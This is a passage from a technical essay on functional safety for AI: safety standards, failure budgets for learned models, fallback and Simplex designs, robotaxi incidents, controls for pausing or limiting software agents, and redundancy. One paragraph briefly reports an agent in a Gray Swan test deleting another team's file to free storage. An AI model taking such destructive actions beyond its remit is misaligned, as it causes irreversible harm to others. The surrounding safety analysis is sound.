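Part 7 of the standard supports this reading. It describes AI as an efficient way to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. This sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s rather than neural networks, which have no such rules.

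"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Developers may still use a technique with this grade if they justify the choice in their safety planning and agree on it with the assessor. At SIL 1, the standard neither recommends nor discourages AI for fault correction.

In practice, though, Sovrano and Masetti are nearly right about learned models, because the rest of Part 3 is a bigger obstacle than the entry. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) explains that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. For example, a team is supposed to trace each safety requirement to the software that fulfils it. For a learned model, the team may not even be able to write a precise requirement, as with the car that has to recognise every pedestrian. Statistical testing could in theory replace this kind of analysis,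 but Ladkin notes that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC, the scope of Part 1 now clarifies how the standard applies to AI, using a set of "software technology classes". The committee has had the "not recommended" entry under review, but IEC's list of significant changes to Part 3 does not mention it, so it is unclear what will happen to the entry.

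### Usage levels and technology classes

The software technology classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI. India has adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text. The report gives information but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI in two ways, by what the AI does and by how well existing methods can deal with it.

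What the AI does determines its *usage level*. A warehouse cart could have AI at all six levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A vision model triggers the brake when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for signs of brake wear and informs a technician |
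| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner avoids busy aisles, so the cart brakes for people less often |
| D | Kept separate, with no effect on the safety function | A model on an isolated computer counts pallets |

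The *technology class* depends on whether known safety methods are sufficient for the technology. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing safety standards. These standards are insufficient for class II, but extra methods, such as additional testing or a monitor that limits the outputs, can compensate. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

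TR 5469 then combines the two scales. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level, as can any technology at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs a suitable set of additional requirements. TR 5469 offers no solution for class III technology at those levels. Levels A1 to C cover only models that finish learning before use, so if a cart continues to learn during use, that learning must not affect its brakes.

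The classification is weakest at the border between classes II and III. A model belongs to class II if its developers can identify methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk, but the developers are usually trying to find out whether such methods exist when they classify it. The class can also depend on the application. A vision model for a closed warehouse with four lighting conditions might be in class II, while a similar model for city streets might be in class III.

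Ladkin raises a different objection, that TR 5469's description of AI systems doesn't fit all of them. In the report, an AI system typically consists of a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle and shows that some AI doesn't work this way. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces, so that the pilot could fly normally even if some surfaces had stopped working. The network sent its output straight into the control loop instead of answering queries. Prediction is only an example in the report, as Ladkin acknowledges, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. It still matters, because courts may treat even a purely informative report as a guide to good practice.

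The successor to TR 5469, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set out requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The series is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and drafts at this stage usually need at least one more round.

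The draft of the new IEC 61508 in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of class II software will have to meet requirements that don't exist yet. The draft of Part 1 does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. The corresponding sentence in the draft of Part 3, as BSI published it for comment, is garbled and could be read as either including or excluding class III.

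TS 22440 may also cover risk reductions below SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Michael Kindermann (2025) writes that the work is heading in this direction. He heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in writing the new rules. He says some people would prefer light regulation for such small risk reductions, but he worries about developers who put some data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. He would ask them how they manage requirements and versions, and what proof they have that the concept works. Extending the rules below SIL 1 seems sensible, because the table of failure-free hours suggests that it will be hard to demonstrate anything better than SIL 1 for many learned models.

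Kindermann also points out that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk. One day they might instead ask why he didn't use AI that would have prevented an accident.

### Learned components in aircraft and machines

Aviation's software rules have the same difficulty. DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements and to check how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A neural network passes these coverage checks too easily because its code mostly multiplies and adds, with very few decisions. A handful of pictures can exercise nearly all of the code but reveal almost nothing about the network's millions of learned numbers.

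The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the model will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the trained model on data held back from training. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (level 2). It leaves more autonomous systems (level 3) for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI and asked for comments.

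Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both publish aerospace standards, has been developing a matching industry standard for building and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The standard, numbered SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, concentrates on models that finish learning before they are installed. An adaptive network like the one in NASA's F-15, which also learned in flight, would fall outside it.

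The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is more open to learning in use. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and covers the warehouse cart. Manufacturers must involve an independent body in assessing the conformity of safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer must be able to correct it at all times. The system must record data about its safety-related decisions, and these records must be available for a year.

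A cart that learns from near misses could therefore be legal, even though TR 5469 has no method for making it safe. The independent body will have little technical guidance for judging it. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the sale, since it acquired its behaviour through machine learning but does not evolve in the warehouse. If the term excludes such models, most vision models on the market would avoid the mandatory outside assessment, although they can miss a crouching person just as easily.

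### Should a model have a share of the failure budget?

None of these documents settles how a model's errors should count towards a SIL. Braband and Schäbe argue that learned models are statistical models, similar in principle to a line fitted through points, and therefore have a probability of error like any statistical procedure. They propose that developers reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the model and leave the rest for the hardware.

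The cart in the quiet warehouse may fail dangerously at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Suppose its designers allot half of this rate to the hardware and half to the vision model, and somebody steps in front of the cart once an hour. The model may then miss at most one person in a million. A model that detects 99.9% of people misses one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times too many. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets the target, the designers would need 3 million encounters without a miss.

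Even this is too generous, because the hardware and the model fail in different ways. When the brake breaks, there is only a 1% chance that somebody is in the way, and the permitted failure rate already takes this into account. The model gets no such allowance, because it can only miss a person who is there. If it missed one person in a million encounters, and half of those people could not jump clear, somebody would break a leg every 2 million hours, 50 times as often as the company tolerates. To cause no more injuries than the hardware does, the model could miss only one person in 100 million. The designers therefore have to return to the original risk calculation instead of dividing a SIL's failure rate between the hardware and the model.

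Calculating such a small error rate is difficult too. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the classifier draws a line between the two groups. If the line is five standard deviations from the centre of each group, the error rate is about one in 3.5 million. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. If the designers knew only the average and standard deviation of each group, the error rate could be as high as one in 26. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, which is not the case for pictures of people in a warehouse.

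The main objection is that a model tends to repeat its errors in similar situations, so they are not random. Like the car that missed the carnival costume, a cart that misses a worker kneeling to read a low label will miss the next one too. The error rate therefore depends on how often people kneel, and it would jump if the company moved its labels to the bottom shelf, even with the same model. A relay's failure rate can also depend on its surroundings, but heat and vibration are much easier to measure than all the ways people can look different.

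This objection rules out a failure rate that belongs to the model alone, but a rate for a given environment still makes sense, because the input varies by chance even if the model does not. IEC 61508 already accepts operating statistics for conventional software, whose faults are also systematic. TR 5469 includes an assessment that treats an AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour, in nearly the same words as Braband and Schäbe, but omits their step of taking a share of the failure budget. It also warns that such an assessment gives no hard upper limit on errors and only works if the test data are similar enough to the data in use.

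Leaving the model out of the budget would be worse. If its errors counted only as systematic faults, a team could follow every recommended technique, calculate a very low failure rate for the camera and the brake, and claim SIL 2 for a cart that fails to detect one person in a thousand. The proposal is most useful for exposing such claims. Testing can prove that a model exceeds its share of the budget, but not that it will stay within it, because the environment may change. Most vision models will probably fall far short of SIL 2, and the designers will need something other than the model to make up the difference.

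## Safe states and fallback behaviour

If a vision model will sometimes miss a person, designers have to decide how the rest of the machine should respond. They usually start from the *safe state*, a condition in which the risk is acceptably low. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed how the car industry describes ways of reaching a safe state in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, and found that engineers use the same terms for different things. Some use "fail-operational" to describe a car that continues its trip after a fault, while others use it for a car that only works long enough to stop safely.

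### Stopping, carrying on and falling silent

An electromagnet holds a railway signal at green. If the power fails, a weight turns the signal to red and the next train stops. The signal is *fail-safe* because it stops performing its function and enters a safe state. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes this as withdrawing a permit for the hazardous operation. If the permit is an electric current, a cut cable stops the operation just as a deliberate command would.

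A fail-safe design protects only against particular faults. A railway signal near Clapham Junction in London was designed to turn red if its circuit lost current, but in 1988 a loose wire fed current into the circuit and kept the signal from turning red. The collision that followed killed 35 people.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so it has to be *fail-operational*, which means that it keeps performing its function after a failure. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, although it climbs more slowly. When some of an Airbus A320's flight computers or sensors fail, it loses automatic protections, such as the one against stalling, but still responds to the pilot's controls. Engineers call this gradual loss of performance *graceful degradation*. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full required performance and call those that continue with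 reduced performance "fail-degraded". Their example of the latter is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

Suppose a computer in a hospital ward monitors the heart rhythms of twenty patients and sounds an alarm if a rhythm becomes dangerous. If the program crashes, the ward is as quiet as it would be if all twenty patients were well. Switching off is therefore the wrong response to a fault in this system. A better design adds a separate battery-powered buzzer that sounds if five seconds pass without a signal from the computer. The safe state also requires nurses who go to the bedsides when they hear the buzzer.

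Whether a failure is safe can therefore depend on what surrounds the part that failed. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system in which two motors turn the wheels together. Suppose steering needs 10 units of torque, and motor A detects a fault and switches itself off:

- If motor B can supply 10 units alone, the steering is fail-operational.
- If motor B can supply only 6 units, and these are enough to steer safely at low speed, the steering is fail-degraded.
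- If motor B can supply only 1 unit and the driver can no longer steer safely, the steering is fail-unsafe.

Motor A fails in the same way each time and is fail-safe on its own. A supplier who sells a "fail-safe" component therefore guarantees very little about the safety of the finished car.

### The four parts of a fallback

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and can lose its radio signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. Like any fallback, this one has four parts, shown here with some invented details:

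- *Trigger:* the drone receives no radio signal for five seconds.
- *Transition:* it flies back along the path it has recorded.
- *End state:* it stands at the mine entrance with its rotors off.
- *Recovery:* a technician finds out why the signal failed and clears the drone for its next flight.

For each fail-safe strategy, Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to record the threshold that triggers it, the maximum response time and the intended end state. They also ask how reliably the system reaches that state and how much damage is acceptable on the way. Few guidelines mention damage during the transition, but it matters for the drone. It would be reasonable to accept a scratched propeller guard to get the drone out of the mine, but a collision could, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion.

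The system also has to trigger the fallback early enough to complete the transition to the safe state. Suppose the drone's battery lasts 20 minutes and the operator wants a 2-minute reserve. After flying into the mine for 9 minutes, the drone needs another 9 minutes to get back, so it has to turn around then even if its radio still works. If it turned back only when the battery was low, it would not have enough charge to get out.

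Two textbooks that Stolte and colleagues cite require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as an external reset. Without this rule, a warehouse cart that stopped because of a flickering camera might drive off as soon as the picture returned, even if a worker was leaning over it to see what was wrong.

Stopping also costs money. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that machines conventionally shut down when a safety function detects a fault in itself, and it looks for ways to keep them running without exposing people to unacceptable risks. For example, a machine might finish its batch at reduced speed. This is reasonable if the remaining protection is sufficient, but it gives the owner an incentive to put off the repair.

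Some faults leave no time for a fallback. NASA's *HR-37* requires crewed space systems to be able to isolate and recover from faults that would cause a catastrophe, but states that engineers cannot detect or isolate all of them in time. The only protection against the remaining faults is to prevent them.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a capable one

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed *Simplex*, a design for using a controller that nobody can prove safe. A capable but unproven controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller can do much less, but it can always bring the machine to a safe state if it takes over early enough. Switching logic, which engineers also have to verify, determines when the simple controller must take over.

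Take a robot that carries blood samples along a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second. It brakes gently, at 1 metre per second every second, so that the samples don't spill. A neural network steers it around people and trolleys, and the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. Half a second passes between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The robot therefore needs

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres

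to stop. As long as there are more than 3 metres of clear floor ahead, the network can do whatever it likes. The switch has to happen before the distance falls below 3 metres. If it happens at 2.5 metres, the robot has only 1.5 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second.

In practice, the threshold has to be higher. If the switching logic measures the distance ten times a second, the robot travels 0.2 metres between measurements, so the threshold should be at least 3.2 metres. The threshold also has to allow for people moving. A nurse walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.75 metres in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, so it would have to switch at 6.75 metres to stop before they meet. At a blind corner where only 1.5 metres of floor are visible, the same formula limits the robot to about 1.3 metres per second. The designers could therefore combine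 Simplex with graceful degradation and slow the robot down before corners, so that it needs an emergency stop less often.

Simplex is attractive for machine learning because engineers can retrain the network without verifying it again, as long as the other two components stay the same. However, the switching logic needs a correct distance. If it takes the distance from the same vision model that fails to recognise a crouching person, the robot won't brake. A laser scanner that reacts to any solid object would be a better source because it doesn't have to recognise the object.

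The monitor proposed in *Taming Silent Failures* would play a similar role in cars. The AI component performs a function at level D, the strictest of the car industry's four integrity levels, but engineers might verify the monitor only to level B. That seems too low if the AI is unproven, because ISO 26262 lets designers split a level D requirement into two level B requirements only if both components meet level B. If the AI can't be credited with meeting level B, the monitor has to meet level D on its own.

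The switching logic can also be too cautious. In a busy corridor, a threshold of 6.75 metres would keep the robot braking for most of the day, so the hospital would gain little from its neural network. Farrell and colleagues warn that autonomous systems in general can end up safe only because they have little autonomy left.

The main limitation is that some tasks have no simple controller. Braking in a straight line is enough for the robot, but a car on a motorway also has to steer. Stolte and colleagues describe a German research project, UNICARagil, in which the normal driving software continually prepares an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part. If that software fails, a separate system called Safe Halt uses the last path prepared, so it doesn't have to plan its own, but it depends on that path being good. For a language model that answers medical questions, it is hard to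 imagine a simple verified replacement other than a message telling the user to ask a doctor.

### IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009-2024 is the standard most directly concerned with these designs. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), which authorised the project, said the standard would show developers how to test and certify a system and how to rate it on a scale "from weak to strong" according to how safely it fails. It would also cover ways to improve systems that did badly.

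The published scope no longer mentions the scale, certification or improvement. IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a practical, technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Developers, users and regulators can use it to design them in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the standard still shows the old scope, so a buyer relying on it could expect a grading system that IEEE no longer advertises.

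In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the working group that wrote the 45-page standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework". IEEE's index terms for the standard include anomalous behaviour, hazardous situations, acceptable risk and residual risk, but nothing about grades or certificates. Index terms are only a rough guide to a document, but together with the shorter scope, they suggest that the standard helps developers decide what their fallback should do and is less useful for comparing two finished products.

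A scale from weak to strong would be hard to build. Stolte and colleagues argue that labels such as "fail-safe" apply to a particular combination of faults, and that a single combination the design doesn't cover invalidates the label for the whole system. A robot with 20 possible faults needs 20 tests if only one fault occurs at a time. Pairs of faults add 190 tests, and there are more than a million combinations in all. Testers could still grade a robot by the number of simultaneous faults it survives, or by how often it reaches its safe state in a fixed set of trials. Either grade would let a hospital compare robots, although a robot could still fail in a way nobody had listed.

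The original project also focused on stopping. IEEE justified the project by the need for clear criteria "to terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely and consistently. Stopping suits a warehouse cart, but a system on an aircraft or in a ward of heart patients needs to keep operating in some form.

IEEE expected to submit the finished standard for approval in October 2019, but approved it in May 2024 and published it that July. To support the work, the group compiled a list of published literature, which had grown to 505 sources when it was publicly released. Wallace warns that a source's place on the list does not mean it influenced the standard. The list is also not evidence that machines designed to the standard fail more safely than other machines, because showing that would require comparing the two.

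Unlike most standards discussed so far, this one is available free through the IEEE GET programme. Farrell and colleagues describe it as initial guidance. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, covers how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously in operation. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024 and has not yet published the standard.

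### The minimal risk condition on real streets

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a state that reduces the risk of a crash, such as being stopped at the roadside with the hazard lights on. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, introduced the term. At level 4, the car has to reach this state without help from a driver.

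The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead, because the lowest risk available may still be high. Stolte and colleagues point out that a draft of ISO 21448 treated the minimal risk condition as a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes between them. A car that loses its steering and stops in the fast lane may have reached a minimal risk condition, but it is not in a safe state.

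In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered critical injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and that the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

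The car detected a collision, which triggered the fallback as intended, and the roadside is normally a reasonable place to stop. The harm occurred while the car was moving there. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. Staying still is right when somebody is under the car, but wrong if another vehicle has pushed it onto a level crossing. Any fixed rule will be wrong in some cases, and a car that has just been in a crash may have damaged sensors and therefore less information for choosing between rules.

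California suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the state's Public Utilities Commission accused the company of covering up details of the incident, according to OccupySF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little time to find out whether the new fallback worked.

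Two years later, cars caused trouble by staying where they were. A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, the city's largest robotaxi operator, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. However, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

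Waymo (2026) gave the regulator a more detailed account. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars coped well for several hours. Requests rose far above their usual number from about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

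SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars there. SFCTA also describes more serious consequences than Waymo does. It reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

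A rise in requests to remote staff can stop this many cars even if none of them breaks down. Suppose 800 cars are driving and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. (These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.) If each car needs an answer once every 30 minutes, about 27 requests arrive per minute and no car waits long. If the lights fail and each car needs an answer every 10 minutes, 80 requests a minute arrive at first. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until only 400 cars are still moving. The other 400 stand still, each waiting an average of 10 minutes for an answer.

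Waiting for confirmation from remote staff is a sensible fallback for one car at an unusual junction, but it fails when hundreds of cars do it together, because they share those staff and the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes gridlock hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, although the cars were designed to wait in the road.

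Waymo has since introduced an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. This would probably have helped, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo can also mark an area as without power so that cars there need less confirmation, but this gives people fewer chances to catch a car that is about to make a mistake.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking. Missy Cummings of George Mason University disagreed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) and called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote operators. She has a good case, because as long as Waymo keeps the number of operators secret, nobody outside the company can check whether the queue would form again after an earthquake.

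More recently, California barred Waymo's cars from state freeways because some had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In those cases, the fallback presumably started too late or not at all.

### Pausing, undoing and reducing permissions

The operator of a software agent can pause it, undo its actions or reduce its permissions. Each of these measures resembles a fallback for machines, but the agent that reorders medicines for a hospital shows that the resemblance is limited.

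Pausing an agent corresponds to an emergency stop. The agent keeps acting until it is paused, so its stopping distance can be measured in actions. If it places one order a minute and a monitor takes 15 minutes to detect a problem, 15 more orders go out before the pause. A pause may also interrupt a task. If the agent has cancelled an order for vancomycin with one supplier but not yet placed it with another, the hospital is left with no delivery on the way. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent pause only between complete tasks, or by having it place the new order before it cancels the old one.

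Even a well-timed pause is not a safe state for long, since the wards continue to use 40 vials a day. The hospital could borrow the Simplex design and switch to a fixed rule that orders vancomycin whenever the stock falls below a certain level. A delivery takes two days, so 80 vials seem to be enough. But if up to a day passes before anyone notices that the agent has stopped and switches to the rule, the hospital needs

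40 × (1 + 2) = 120 vials

at the moment the agent stops. This is the same calculation as for the robot in the corridor, with vials in place of metres.

Reducing permissions is the agent's version of limp-home mode. The agent could continue to forecast demand and draft orders, while the pharmacist checks and sends them. This preserves most of the benefit, but the pharmacist may then have 30 drafts to read each morning. It also works only if something outside the agent enforces the limit, such as the supplier's website rejecting the agent's password. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because the malfunction may affect how the agent follows instructions.

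Operators can undo some of a software agent's actions, a fallback that moving machines lack because a collision can't be reversed. A hospital can restore an altered stock record from a backup, as long as the agent has no access to the backup. It can also cancel an order until the supplier ships it. But restoring old data can cause new errors. If nurses took 12 vials after the agent corrupted the record, the previous night's backup will still list them. The operator therefore needs a log of every change and has to reverse only the agent's.

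Some acts cannot be undone. If the agent emails a supplier the name of a patient with HIV, it can ask the supplier to delete the message, but the patient's privacy is already lost. When the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file to free up storage, the damage was irreversible only if nobody had a copy. The agent's designers could have made the deletion reversible by having "delete" move files to a holding area for 30 days, but that would not have freed any space in the meantime.

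Irreversible actions have to be checked before the system carries them out, because stopping it after even one is too late. One option is to require approval, which becomes less useful as the number of requests grows. Another is to delay each action so that a monitor or a person has time to cancel it. An hour's delay would make little difference to the hospital's routine orders, which take two days to arrive anyway, but if a warning about a recalled drug were delayed by an hour, a nurse could give a patient the drug in the meantime.

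## Redundancy and independent checks

Delaying an agent's order gives a second system time to check it, but this only helps if the second system doesn't make the same mistake. *Redundancy* means using more components than a task needs, so that one can replace or check another. The AI Act names it as a way to make high-risk systems robust.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Redundancy may achieve this, and may include "backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the clause and gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves "predetermined boundaries".

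The clause treats fail-safe plans as a kind of redundancy, but redundancy keeps a function going after something fails, while a fail-safe plan stops the function. If a hospital keeps its patient records on two servers and one crashes, the other takes over. A fail-safe plan would take the records offline, so that nobody reads a wrong blood group from a damaged file. The clause permits both and leaves providers to decide which their system needs.

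It is also unclear how much resilience is enough. Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds weaker than "as resilient as possible". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that "as resilient as possible" defines what "appropriate" means. Taken literally, that standard would have no limit, because a provider can always add another server. But they point out that providers have to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act accepts some residual risk. With these limits, the two standards are fairly close.

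Nolte and colleagues note that the Act is stricter about robustness than about cybersecurity, where a system only has to be "resilient". They suggest this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers. They also argue that providers must assess each component, including each model, individually and then combine the results. Combining them is the difficult part, because two components that do well in separate tests can still fail at the same time for the same reason.

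### Copies of a police classifier

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives a more practical reading of the clause in a non-binding guide to robustness dated 10 December 2025. For redundancy, the guide recommends automatic backups of data, models and logs, tools for restoring them, and servers in several places. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible and switch itself off if they do not respond within a time "established as safe".

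One of the guide's examples is software that helps the police recognise false complaints. People can file a complaint at any police station at any time, so the software always has to be available. Its provider therefore runs it in several data centres with duplicate storage and servers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two data centres are each out of action 1% of the time. If their breakdowns are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. Now suppose people file 20,000 genuine complaints a year and the model wrongly labels one in 200 of them as false. That makes 100 errors a year however many data centres there are, because they all run the same model. AESIA considers this kind of error especially serious, since the police would not deal with the complaint properly.

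A new mistake can also spread to every identical copy. In the example, a tool tests each new version of the software and then distributes it to all the data centres, so a fault that the tests miss reaches every location. Elsewhere, the guide mentions the sensible precaution of releasing a new model to a small group of users first and watching how it performs.

The guide addresses wrong answers mostly through testing and correction. In one example, the provider changes 5% of the words in a complaint at random and checks that the label stays the same, and officers can record wrong labels for use in later training. Another example, a system that ranks employees for promotion, comes closer to a real backup. If some of an employee's records are missing, the system alerts staff and can produce an alternative ranking based on estimates of the missing information. This ranking can be right where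 the first one is wrong because the system calculates it differently.

The service must run around the clock, but officers can read complaints without the software. Shutting it down automatically is therefore fairly harmless, as long as they treat every unlabelled complaint as genuine.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Suppose two channels (complete chains from sensor to action) each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together

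0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the result is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands. The shared failures make the pair about 100 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. A third channel barely helps if the common cause disables that one too:

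| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 10% | Once in 10,000 | Once in 10,000 |

A power cut, a flood, a badly trained technician or a design flaw can each be the common cause of several failures. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

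### How nuclear plants deal with it

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down if, for example, the coolant gets too hot. Under the *single-failure criterion*, it must still be able to do this after any one component has failed. A common design has four channels, each with its own sensors, and shuts the reactor down when any two signal a problem. If one channel is out for repair and another fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. Requiring two signals also prevents a single false alarm from shutting the reactor down.

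The criterion applies to one failure at a time, so it does not cover a cause that disables all four channels. Nuclear regulators therefore also expect separation, such as different rooms and power supplies, and *diversity*, which means doing the same job in different ways. US rules, for example, require two independent systems, based on different principles, to control the nuclear reaction. In many plants, these are control rods and boron dissolved in the cooling water. Designers of digital protection systems must also consider a software fault that disables every channel at once, and may need a different kind of backup.

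The broader principle is *defence in depth*, a series of layers, each meant to work if the previous ones fail. The first layer is careful design and operation to prevent problems. Control systems then correct small deviations, safety systems deal with accidents, further measures limit the damage if the reactor core melts, and emergency plans protect people nearby.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi showed why duplicate backups are not enough. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Then a tsunami flooded most of the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. One generator, in a separate building on higher ground, kept supplying power to two of the plant's six reactors. Because it was air-cooled, it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had destroyed.

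By these rules, the police software is well protected against losing a data centre, but a single mistake by the model makes the whole system fail.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The software version of diversity is *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program for the same job without talking to each other, and the programs run side by side. With three programs, the majority can outvote one that is wrong, so the function continues. With two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the system needs a fail-safe. Knight and Leveson describe two early uses of such pairs. On the Airbus A310, the system for the wing flaps and slats disconnected if its two programs disagreed for too long, and the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

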